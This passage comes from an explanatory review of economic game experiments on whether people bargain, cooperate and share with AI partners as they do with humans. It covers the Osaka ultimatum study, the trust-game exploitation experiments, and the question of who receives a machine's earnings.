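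This arithmetic also weakens the evidence that people were more willing to give up points to punish the AI than to punish a person. Fu and colleagues counted a refusal as costly if the student then asked for less in real terms than she had just turned down. All 18 refusals of GPT-5.4 were costly, compared with 11 of the 15 refusals of a person. But refusing an offer of 40 is costly by design unless the student then demands all 100 points, whereas some human proposers offered less than 40, which gave responders a chance to do better by refusing.

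Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. Acceptance of GPT-5.4's low offers rose to nearly 100% in the later rounds, while acceptance of low offers from people changed only modestly. In the last five rounds, students were significantly less likely to accept a low offer from a person than from the AI, the pattern Sanfey and colleagues found. Perhaps students learned that there was no point in punishing GPT-5.4 but still resented stingy people. Students who bargained with the AI also reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with people, and were less likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers.

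Another possible cause of the late gap is that people bargaining with each other faced worse offers by the end. Students lowered their offers by about one point per round, while GPT-5.4 kept offering 40. Fu and colleagues adjust for offer size, but the adjustment can't be very reliable when nearly all of GPT-5.4's offers are identical.

When the first offer failed, 11 of 15 negotiations between two students ended with both getting nothing, compared with 5 of 38 between a student and GPT-5.4 in the second group. People may be more stubborn with each other than with an AI, but GPT-5.4 also made it easy to settle, because its counteroffers after a refusal averaged 58 points.

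### How much weight can the Osaka experiment bear?

Students refused very few offers: 15 low offers from a person, 18 from GPT-5.4, and 3 when there was a possible beneficiary. Each group had only 26 students, who each answered about five opening offers, so a few stubborn students could have produced most of the refusals. A simple comparison of the acceptance rates, 86.0% and 97.6%, gives a probability below 0.001 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but it treats every answer as coming from a different person. The difference is significant only at the 5% level in regressions that allow for repeated answers by the same student. The evidence for lower offers to GPT-5.4 is somewhat stronger, with significance at the 1% level in a similar analysis.

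All the students came from one Japanese university, 42% studied engineering, and 86% used ChatGPT regularly. People with less experience of language models might see the situation differently.

The offers were also rarely low enough to be insulting. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40%, and students' low offers to each other averaged about 39 points, so the two groups faced similar offers overall. Sanfey and colleagues found that people treated the computer more leniently than a person when it offered 10% or 20% of the money. The equal acceptance rates therefore don't contradict the 2003 result, and they provide little evidence of how people would respond if GPT-5.4 offered them 10 points.

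### ChatGPT answering for a person

A much larger experiment also found lower offers to an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games online. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one player, but that player still received the money. In four of the six versions of the experiment, participants gave separate answers for when the other person decided and when ChatGPT did.

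Participants in the ultimatum game offered an average of 4.81 out of 10 units when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond on a person's behalf. The difference is 2.8% of the total, close to the difference of 3.5 points out of 100 in Osaka.

This can't be because the money was useless to the recipient. Participants may have expected ChatGPT to accept lower offers than people would. It did, although they had no chance to learn this during the experiment. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the decision, rating their concern at 2.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.26 when a person decided. Both motives may have contributed. People may feel less obliged to be fair to someone who has left the decision to a machine, or they may forget about the person when they think about the machine.

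Some participants could personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Personalizing it did not make others treat it more like the person it represented. When participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, they behaved much as they did towards a person.

As responders, participants stated the smallest offer they would accept, which averaged 4.12 units from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it amounts to half a percent of the sum. It is also the opposite of Sanfey and colleagues' result, since people demanded slightly more from the AI. Asking everyone to answer for both a person and ChatGPT may have encouraged some to give two different numbers, so the true differences in offers and demands could be smaller.

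### Do people resent an AI's low offers more or less?

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) had participants play 21 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, with offers that were fair, too low or too generous. Participants rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and reported feeling worse about low offers from an AI. They rejected offers that gave them more than half more often when they came from a person.

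In the formula, this looks like a larger *a* and a smaller *b* towards the AI. People resented being behind it more than being behind a person, and minded being ahead of it less. But the formula can't easily explain why people turn down generous offers. Accepting 80 points out of 100 is worth 80 − 60*b*, so refusing makes sense only if *b* is above 1.33, more than twice the highest value Fehr and Schmidt assumed. People may refuse such an offer from a person because it embarrasses them or makes them suspicious, and they may not react that way to an offer from an AI.

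Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents in a one-shot ultimatum game. Nor did it generally matter whether the algorithm imitated human behaviour, maximized its own gains or came with no explanation. However, participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. A proposer gives up money by offering more, and a responder by refusing an offer. A possible beneficiary also affected behaviour in the Osaka experiment, but in a different way. Proposers there did not offer significantly more, and responders refused less.

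Repeated rounds may explain part of the conflicting findings on low offers. In a single round, refusing an offer can only punish the proposer. A responder with many rounds ahead can also refuse an early offer in the hope of getting better ones later, and she may think this more likely to work on an AI than on a stubborn person. People might also see more intention in a modern conversational AI than in the computer used in 2003, and so take its offers more personally. Ozkes and colleagues' result is some evidence against this, because people treated an algorithm that imitated humans no differently from one that maximized its gains.

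### Choosing whom to bargain with

People in these experiments could not choose whether the other side's decisions came from an AI, so those who dislike bargaining with one could not avoid it. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 480 participants in which responders in an extended ultimatum game could choose to bargain with a person, a person using an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI system. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, responders showed substantial aversion to the autonomous AI, and many preferred a human even when that cost them money.

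Responders' willingness to pay to avoid the AI suggests that they had reasons beyond expecting worse offers from it. They may dislike bargaining with a machine, or want a proposer who can understand why a low offer is insulting. With either motive, a responder could pay to avoid the AI and still, if she had to bargain with it, accept the same offers she would from a person.

In a market, people may also think an AI has information they lack. Fu and colleagues describe consumer experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. This belief can't matter much when two players divide a known sum, because both can see what a fair share would be. But a customer who accepts a high price from an AI seller may believe the price is right, in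 which case her acceptance is weak evidence of whether she would tolerate unfairness from a machine.

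## Do people return an AI's cooperation?

In one-shot games, Americans return a person's cooperation about twice as often as an AI's, although they expect both to be equally cooperative. The gap seems to be smaller in Japan. Under some conditions, people cooperate with an AI as much as with a person, but part of that cooperation is probably self-interested.

### Nine experiments on exploiting an AI

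People who cooperate less with an AI than with a person may expect the AI to defect, or they may be more willing to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, with either another participant or an AI agent. In eight of the experiments, they also predicted what the other player would do.

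The researchers didn't deceive anyone about whom they were playing. They recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game and programmed the AI to cooperate equally often. In most experiments, they described the AI as software in development that would respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do.

The first experiment was a simplified trust game. If the trustor ends the game at once, each player gets 30 points, worth 60 cents. If she passes the decision to the trustee, he can either give them 70 points each or take 100 and leave her with nothing. Trustors passed the decision to an AI 78% of the time and to a person 74% of the time. But when participants were trustees, 75% shared with a person who had passed them the decision and only 34% shared with an AI that had done the same. Trustees knew the other player had already cooperated, so distrust can't explain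 the difference.

The researchers also used three games in which both players choose at the same time: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In chicken, a player scores the most points by defecting against a cooperator, but if both defect, both get nothing. In the stag hunt, players get 100 points each if both cooperate, while a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does.

| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
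|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustor | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, trustee | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant. People cooperated less with the AI than with the person as trustees and in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. They cooperated about equally with both as trustors and in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates too.

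The stag hunt also tests whether people like to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes 50 points ahead but earns 50 points instead of the 100 she would have earned by cooperating. Of those who expected the AI to cooperate, 91% cooperated, compared with 98% of those who expected a person to. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small difference to participants being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

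In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, *b* measures a trustee's guilt at being ahead. In this game, taking everything is worth 100 − 100*b* to him and sharing is worth 70, so he shares if *b* is above 0.3. About three quarters of trustees acted as if their *b* was above 0.3 towards a person, but only a third did towards an AI. The formula has no term for gratitude, so if trustees felt less need to repay the AI, this would also show up as a smaller *b*.

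A trustee may not feel that he owes the trustor anything, since she stood to gain by trusting him. For the ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner could cooperate only out of kindness. The participant can stop the game or hand the decision to her partner. The partner can also stop, and earns as much by stopping as he could hope to earn by continuing. If he continues anyway, the participant chooses between $1 each and $2 for herself alone. Participants were about as willing to hand the decision to an AI (91%) as to a person (86%). When the partner continued, 21 of 49 participants (43%) shared with a person and 11 of 51 (22%) with an AI.

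The trust game provides the strongest evidence. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are significant only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference just in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-tailed test, both gaps would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

Four of the nine experiments tested whether the description of the AI mattered. The researchers gave some participants no information about how the AI made decisions, and told others that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. In the game of chicken, more people cooperated than in the earlier experiments. Karpus and colleagues think this was partly because participants exploited the AI somewhat less and partly because people were more cautious and cooperative in general during the Covid-19 pandemic.

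### Guilt, gratitude and anger

Karpus and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about the outcome. The difference was starkest among those who took everything in the ninth experiment, who felt significantly guiltier if they had exploited a person than if they had exploited an AI.

This comparison may understate the difference in guilt. It leaves out people who shared, probably including those who expected to feel very guilty about exploiting their partner. Since more people shared with a person than with an AI, those who exploited a person were probably not very prone to guilt, yet they still felt guiltier than those who exploited an AI. The researchers measured guilt afterwards, so we can't tell whether the lack of guilt caused the exploitation.

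People can also treat a robot and a person alike but feel differently about them. In *Trust in humans and robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) found that people playing trust games invested similar amounts in humans and robots. Social emotions, which concern another party (guilt, for example), differed between games with humans and games with robots, but non-social emotions did not. The emotions depended on how the two players' decisions combined and on whether another person was affected.

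The similar investments match how trustors behaved in Karpus and colleagues' first experiment. A trustor can invest purely in the hope of profit, without caring about the robot. Guilt should matter more when a player can exploit a partner who has already cooperated, which is when Karpus and colleagues' participants treated the AI worse.

Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason people exploit AIs, besides a weaker dislike of inequality. A person who cooperates gives up the chance to take more, and others may feel they should make a similar sacrifice in return. If people think an AI only does what its programming requires, they may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice. The researchers doubt that people treat AIs like members of a rival group. People cooperate less with rivals because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants expected AIs to cooperate as much as humans.

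People do, however, seem willing to punish an AI for treating them unfairly. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see a machine's behaviour as mere programming, because then its unfairness shouldn't offend them either. Perhaps people feel guilty only if they think they have hurt someone, but can feel angry simply because they think they have been cheated. They could then resent a stingy machine without feeling guilty about exploiting a generous one.

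### Smaller gaps in Japan

In 2025, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. They translated the original instructions and reused the American data from the 2021 paper for comparison.

| | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a person | United States, with an AI |
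|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees who shared | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The Japanese trustees shared with the AI more often than the Americans did, even though fewer of them had expected it to cooperate (70%, compared with 83% in the United States). Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a person averaged only 1.5. Japanese participants felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a person or an AI.

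The researchers' data don't establish their claim that exploitation of AIs is absent in Japan. When they combined the trustees with the prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. By their calculation, the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence that the gap is *smaller* in Japan is better, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

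Japanese participants also treat people and AIs differently in some settings. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment in Osaka, students offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other.

Karpus and colleagues suggest three reasons the countries might differ, but they didn't test any of them. They cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings.

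### An AI that acts for a person

Participants in most of these experiments had no reason to think anyone would lose money if they exploited the AI. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) instead used an artificial agent that imitated human play and acted on behalf of a person. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, participants were as likely to cooperate with this agent as with another participant. In games with a fixed number of repetitions, they were less likely to cooperate with it. They were also more likely to exploit it, meaning they defected while expecting it to cooperate.

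People still exploited the agent in repeated games even though it represented someone. We can't tell whether representing a person reduced the exploitation, because Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared the agent only with human players, not with an agent that represented nobody. Dvorak and colleagues also found that cooperation fell when people knew they were facing an AI, in a study where ChatGPT sometimes decided on a person's behalf.

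The gap appeared only in the repeated games, which is surprising. A selfish player has more reason to cooperate when her partner can retaliate in the next round, and this should be true whether the partner is an AI or a human. Perhaps participants thought the agent was less likely than a person to retaliate. If so, they may have cooperated less with the agent because they feared retaliation less, even though they were just as kind to it as to people.

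### An AI that sometimes defects

If people exploit an AI because it is reliably nice, they might cooperate more with one that isn't always nice. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of AI agent with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before each round, the two partners sent two messages each.

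The AI agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed only in the character the researchers told them to play. The "cooperative" agent tried to help its partner, the "selfish" agent looked after itself, and the "fair" agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own. None had instructions to cooperate or defect. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, the fair agents occasionally broke them, and the selfish agents often did.

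Students cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other students. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and nearly a full standard deviation less with the selfish agents. The results were similar when the researchers told students only that their partners might be humans or machines.

Students cooperated little with the selfish agents because they learned to expect defection. The Fehr-Schmidt formula, however, predicts the opposite of the result for the cooperative agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone with a fixed *a* and *b* should be most willing to cooperate when she is surest that her partner will. The cooperative agents should therefore have received the most cooperation, unless students felt less guilty about exploiting them than about exploiting the fair agents.

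Karpus and colleagues' idea about sacrifice might explain this. An agent that always cooperates may seem to have no other option, but one that sometimes defects has shown that it can, so it seems to give something up when it cooperates. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that fair agents resemble people, who are willing to cooperate but stop if others take advantage of them.

The occasional defections may not have caused the difference, because the fair agents also wrote different messages and more often reached agreements to cooperate than the cooperative agents did. A better test would give two agents the same messages and vary only how often they defect.

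Wang and colleagues also paid students for correctly guessing how often other participants in the same condition had cooperated. These guesses predicted students' own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, including how much they trusted their partners. Students may have based their guesses on what they had done themselves, so this doesn't show that a norm caused them to cooperate. Students still seemed to treat fair agents differently from people. They guessed that cooperation with fair agents was more common than cooperation between people, but they cooperated with the agents no more than with people. They also generally broke more promises to AI agents than to other students.

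Students rated the fair agents as less able to feel than humans, so people can apparently cooperate with an AI as much as with a person even if they think it feels less.

### Rewards and punishments

Other researchers changed what players could do to each other instead of changing the AI's character. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players choose how many of their tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so a player earns most by contributing nothing, but everyone earns more if they all contribute than if no one does.

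All the players were human, but the researchers told players in some groups that their three partners were machines, so the groups differed at the start only in this belief. People who thought their partners were machines contributed less, by between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens per round in the basic game. This gap remained when players could pay either to reward or to punish each other, but it disappeared when they could do both, with an estimated range of −1.5 to 2.3 tokens.

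However, the gap narrowed partly because people playing with humans contributed less. Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought they were playing with machines and lowered them by about 1 token among people who knew they were playing with humans. The drop may be due to chance, but if it is real, it accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

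Players also rewarded partners less often when they thought those partners were machines. When only rewards were available, they used 73% of their opportunities to reward people and 47% of those to reward supposed machines. They rarely punished anyone, but they punished supposed machines at least as often as people (about 4% of opportunities, compared with 2% to 3%). This resembles the difference between Karpus and colleagues' results and those that Dolan reports, in that people were less kind to machines but did not punish them less.

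Makovi and colleagues' explanation for why combining rewards and punishments worked has little to do with fairness. When only rewards were available, players who received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped when the machines could also punish them. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it still needs a separate test.

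The penalty may also overstate how differently an individual treats machines. In the "machine" groups, all four players believed the others were machines. If one contributed less, the others saw the pool shrink and may have cut their own contributions in response, so a small initial difference could grow over 20 rounds.

The researchers told some participants in the basic game that only one or two of their partners were machines. These participants contributed as much as those who thought all their partners were human. Perhaps people don't mind helping a machine when the same contribution also helps a person.

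### Talking to GPT-5.2

Conversation can also increase cooperation with machines. In *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021) paired about 500 university students with either a person or a humanoid robot for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students were less likely to cooperate with the robot than with a person, but they became more likely to cooperate after their partner talked to them about a bad outcome.

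Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a similar test with a modern language model. They had 234 participants at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Three groups played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew they were doing so. The first could not send messages, the second could chat with the model before the first round of each game, and the third could chat with it before every round. A fourth group played against other participants and could chat before every round.

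Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single conversation at the start of each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85%. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which probably left little to discuss after the first conversation.

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference is borderline significant overall and indistinguishable from zero in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no machine penalty (lower cooperation with machines than with people) once people can communicate. But they had no group of people playing each other without chat, so we don't know whether there was a penalty without it.

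The participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were also at a different site, Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who played other people were at Birmingham. Participants had 120 seconds per round to chat with GPT-5.2 but 40 seconds to chat with a person, because the AI responded more slowly. These differences are unlikely to produce a jump from 49% to 84%, but they could produce a gap of 8 points.

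### Fairness or self-interest?

A selfish person would also cooperate with GPT-5.2 if she expected it to retaliate. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, each player gets 30 points per round if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 37, and the cooperator gets nothing. The games last five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 150 points each. A player who always defects can expect only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 if the other player cooperates in the first round and then defects for the rest of the game.

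GPT-5.2's play mostly fitted "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Cooperating is the most profitable response to this strategy. The conversations may have worked mainly by convincing people that GPT-5.2 would cooperate if they did, which would be enough to persuade someone to cooperate even if they didn't care about GPT-5.2's payoff.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants used. When participants could chat before every round, about 40% of those playing a person followed tit for tat, compared with none of those playing GPT-5.2. The most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was unconditional cooperation, used by 40%, compared with 15% against a person. As the researchers point out, their data can't cleanly separate the two strategies. GPT-5.2 rarely defected, so we seldom see what people would have done if it had.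 The higher rate of unconditional cooperation is therefore not clear evidence of generosity towards the AI.

People also kept their promises in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but often broke them in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Self-interest could explain the difference, because Anwar and Georgalos's participants had to face the same partner in the next round, while Wang and colleagues' students met a new one each time. However, the experiments also differed in country, payoffs and language model.

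Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found further evidence of self-interest in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people played against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximized profit. Game theory gives a threshold for when players should cooperate in such a game, and this threshold predicted people's behaviour better against the profit-maximizing algorithms than against the human-like ones. So people may follow incentives more closely when they think their opponent does too.

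One-shot games are better evidence of fairness because the partner can't retaliate later. In Karpus and colleagues' first experiment, a third of trustees gave up 60 cents to share with an AI. In their ninth, about a fifth of participants who could have taken everything gave up a dollar. The students in Wang and colleagues' study also had nothing to gain from a partner by cooperating, since they wouldn't play with that partner again. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Niszczota and colleagues (2025) found that communication increases cooperation with language models even in one-shot games.

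Self-interest can't explain these choices, so at least a minority of people seem to follow a norm of returning cooperation even when the partner is an AI. Some trustees may share out of habit or because they don't like to think of themselves as cheats, rather than for the AI's sake. Some participants in dictator games even shared money with rocks. None of the cooperation experiments included a similar control, such as a coin flip in place of the AI's decision to trust the participant. If people shared as often after the coin flip as they did with the AI, we could infer little from their cooperation about how they regard AIs.

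## Are people being fair to the AI or to the person who gets its money?

People are mostly being fair to the person. They share much more with an AI when they know that someone will receive its earnings. Otherwise, some of what they share seems to come from confusion or habit. But they share slightly less with an AI that earns money for a person than with a person directly.

### Where the AI's earnings go

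Most experimenters have not told participants what happens to an AI's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) first reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies to find out whether this matters. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about the machine's earnings. In 14, they learned that the machine earned the money, and in 5 that nobody did. Only 9 studies paid a person, who was the programmer in 2 studies and someone with no part in the task in the other 7.

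The researchers then compared all these arrangements in one online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. Some decision makers played a dictator game, in which they chose 30 times between two ways of paying themselves and a partner. One option always paid them more. The others played a reciprocity game with the same pairs of options, but the partner moved first and could either take a fixed payout or let the participant choose. Letting the participant choose was kind if the partner gave up a higher payoff to do so, and unkind if the fixed payout would have been better for the participant. An algorithm trained on human choices made the machine's moves. The researchers paid out one of the 30 rounds.

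Each participant played with only one kind of partner. The percentages below combine the two games. The parameter *b* is guilt at being ahead in the Fehr-Schmidt formula.

| Who received the partner's earnings, according to the instructions | Earlier studies with this arrangement | How often people chose the more generous option | Estimated *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner, who was a person | – | 29.9% | 0.35 |
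| Another participant, through a machine | 7 | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| No explanation | 132 | 14.5% | About 0 |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% | About 0 |

*Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, a project summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in the dictator game alone, people were almost twice as willing to share when another participant received the machine's money as when they had no information about who received it. The difference was larger between money that went to another participant and money that went to nobody. Across both games, people chose the generous option 24.3% of the time when another participant was paid and 9.4% of the time when nobody was.

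These figures suggest that, of the 29.9%, about 15 percentage points depend on a person getting the money and about 6 depend on dealing with that person directly rather than through a machine. The remaining 9 can't be generosity towards a person, because people shared that often even when nobody gained. The closest thing to generosity for the machine's own sake is the 4-point difference between telling people that the machine earned the money and telling them that nobody did. Even that difference may partly come from people who thought a company would end up with the money.

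The 6-point difference is less certain than the 15-point one, because each group had only about 150 people making 30 related choices each. The published effect sizes don't help much because they are hard to reconcile with the percentages. They are below 0.1 standard deviations for gaps of about 6 points but above 1 for gaps of about 15.

The programmer was one of the experimenters, who put the money back into the research budget. Money that "nobody" received presumably stayed in the same budget. People were still more than twice as generous when the instructions mentioned a programmer, so they were responding to what they had been told, not to where the money went.

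### Guilt, envy and reciprocity

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people put on their partner's payoff. When a participant is ahead, this weight equals *b*. A weight of 0.35 means she would give up a little over half a pound to give a person one pound. She would give up about a third of a pound to give one pound to a machine that earns for someone else, and almost nothing if the machine earns for nobody.

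Participants were about equally envious of people and machines (*a* in the formula), mainly because they were hardly envious of either. The researchers conclude that people dislike having less than their partner, whether that is a person or a machine, but *a* was only 0.07 towards people and between −0.04 and 0.12 towards the various machines, far below the average of 0.467 that Nunnari and Pozzi found. The task may explain the low envy, since people tend to show less of it when they are not bargaining.

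The results on reciprocity also need careful interpretation. After a kind move by a human partner, participants put an extra 0.13 of weight on that partner's payoff. After an unkind move, they still put an extra 0.10 on it, although one would expect them to put less. The researchers point out that every move in this game was either kind or unkind, so both numbers partly reflect general goodwill. The difference between them, 0.03, is a better measure of how much people rewarded kindness. With machines that earned money for nobody, both numbers fell to about zero or slightly below. This drop was therefore mostly a loss of general goodwill, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether people repay a machine's kindness in particular.

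Participants also differed in ways that aren't visible in the averages. The researchers sorted them into three types. One type disliked being ahead and returned kindness, and it made up 73% of participants with a human partner and still more than half of those with a machine that earned money for a person. When nobody received the machine's earnings, 55% of participants were of a type the researchers call "spiteful", meaning that they preferred to be ahead. That word seems too strong, since these participants deprived no one of anything.

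### Convenient guesses

People who had no information about the machine's earnings behaved almost exactly like those who were told the machine kept them. When the researchers asked them after the game where they thought the money went, about 42% said nobody received it, and 4% said it stayed with the experimenter.

The researchers then gave the same instructions to 150 other people, who didn't play. Only 18% of them thought nobody received the money, and 21% thought it stayed with the experimenter. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players formed self-serving beliefs, since it is easier to keep money if you think nobody else would have got it.

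This is plausible, but players answered after they had made their choices. Some may have kept the money without thinking about the machine's share, and only later found a reason why that was fine. Asking half the players before the game and half afterwards would help show whether the excuse causes selfishness or follows it. Different research assistants also sorted the two groups' written answers, which could explain a little of the difference.

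Fewer than half the players said that the money vanished, yet on average the players shared very little. Perhaps not knowing where the money went was enough of an excuse to keep it. Whatever the reason, people in the 132 studies that did not explain what happened to the money were probably less generous towards machines than they would have been if the instructions had named a beneficiary.

Participants may also doubt that a machine has any use for money. In a survey the researchers cite, of 299 people, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement that machines can *behave* as if they desire money, because someone programmed them to, averaged 65.

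### Is it kindness or confusion?

Economists long used computer partners to estimate how much of the generosity between humans in these games is a mistake. They assumed that nobody cares about a computer's payoff, so anyone who gave money to one must have misunderstood the game. They could then use the amount given to computers to estimate how much people give to other humans for the same reason.

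Houser and Kurzban tried this with 52 University of Arizona students in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002). Twenty played in groups of four people, and each of the other 32 played with three computers. In each of ten rounds, students had 50 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. A token they kept was worth one cent to them, and a token in the pool paid half a cent to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore cost a student half a cent. In a human group, it gave the other three members a cent and a half between them, but in a group with computers it benefited no other participant.

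To keep students from contributing in the hope of influencing the computers, Houser and Kurzban reminded them every round that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and told them the computers' total before they chose. Students still put 28.6% of their tokens into the pool, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. The researchers conclude that confusion accounts for about 54% of what people contributed to each other.

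The calculation is valid only if nobody cares about a computer, and Nass and colleagues' hypothesis contradicts that assumption. Someone who thinks people treat computers socially could read the same 28.6% as evidence of kindness toward the computer.

The trend over time supports confusion as the explanation for contributions to the computer groups. These fell from 46% of tokens in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions to human groups fell only from 62% to 51%. Students who had misread the payoffs could notice their mistake over the ten rounds, but those who cared about the computers had no obvious reason to stop contributing. Houser and Kurzban mention other possible motives, such as not wanting to look greedy, helping the experimenter save money, or not believing the instructions. They also point out that announcing the computers' contributions may have made the incentives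 clearer, in which case students playing with humans were more confused than estimated.

Economists commonly divide people into "conditional cooperators", who match what others contribute, and selfish players. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) reports the same types when people played with computers. If someone matches a computer's contributions, the fact that she also matches a person's is weaker evidence that she cares about fairness between people.

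A person can also understand the rules and still treat the computer as a stand-in for a human. In *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) ran a dictator game with 468 participants and two public goods games with 313 each, in which people played with humans or a computer. Those who gave money to the computer reported that they had acted as if they were playing with humans. People's behavior toward the computer also predicted their behavior toward humans.

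The researchers read this second result as support for confusion, though a general habit of sharing would produce it too. They also measured Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. Its link with giving varied within and between the games, and they concluded that both real concern for others and confusion play a part. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) had gone further in *Kindly Confused?*, a conference abstract on two studies. They found that "social" variables predicted cooperation with computers, and thought this cast doubt on the whole distinction between kindness and confusion.

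Some participants who said they gave "as if playing with humans" may have forgotten that their partner was a computer. Others may have found the task strange and answered the more familiar question of what they would give a person. Or they may have given without thinking and come up with this explanation when asked. In each case, we can learn little from the gift about what they think a computer deserves.

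Confusion can't explain why having a beneficiary made such a difference in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, because the rules were equally hard to follow with or without one. But it may explain some of the sharing that remained when nobody received the machine's money. When giving did not increase the total, only 3% to 5% of people gave to a machine without a beneficiary, which the researchers attributed to confusion or to concern about what the experimenter would think. People gave more often when it increased the total, even though nobody would receive the extra money. This also looks like following a rule ("choose the bigger total") even when it serves no purpose.

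### Does a human beneficiary always make a difference?

Results from other experiments seem to conflict with those of von Schenk and colleagues on how much it matters whether a person gets the AI's money. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because some of these experiments compare an AI that earns money for a person with an AI that doesn't, and others compare the AI that earns money with a person.

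| Experiment | How the AI was linked to a person | Were people kinder than to an AI without this link? | Were they as kind as to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Schenk and colleagues | Instructions said a person got its earnings | Yes | Not quite |
| Fu and colleagues | Students had to work out that someone might be paid | Yes as responders, no clear sign as proposers | Yes as responders, no as proposers |
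| Godazgar and colleagues | A player might have delegated decisions to it | No clear sign | No |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | It acted on a person's behalf | Not tested | Yes in one-shot games, no in repeated ones |
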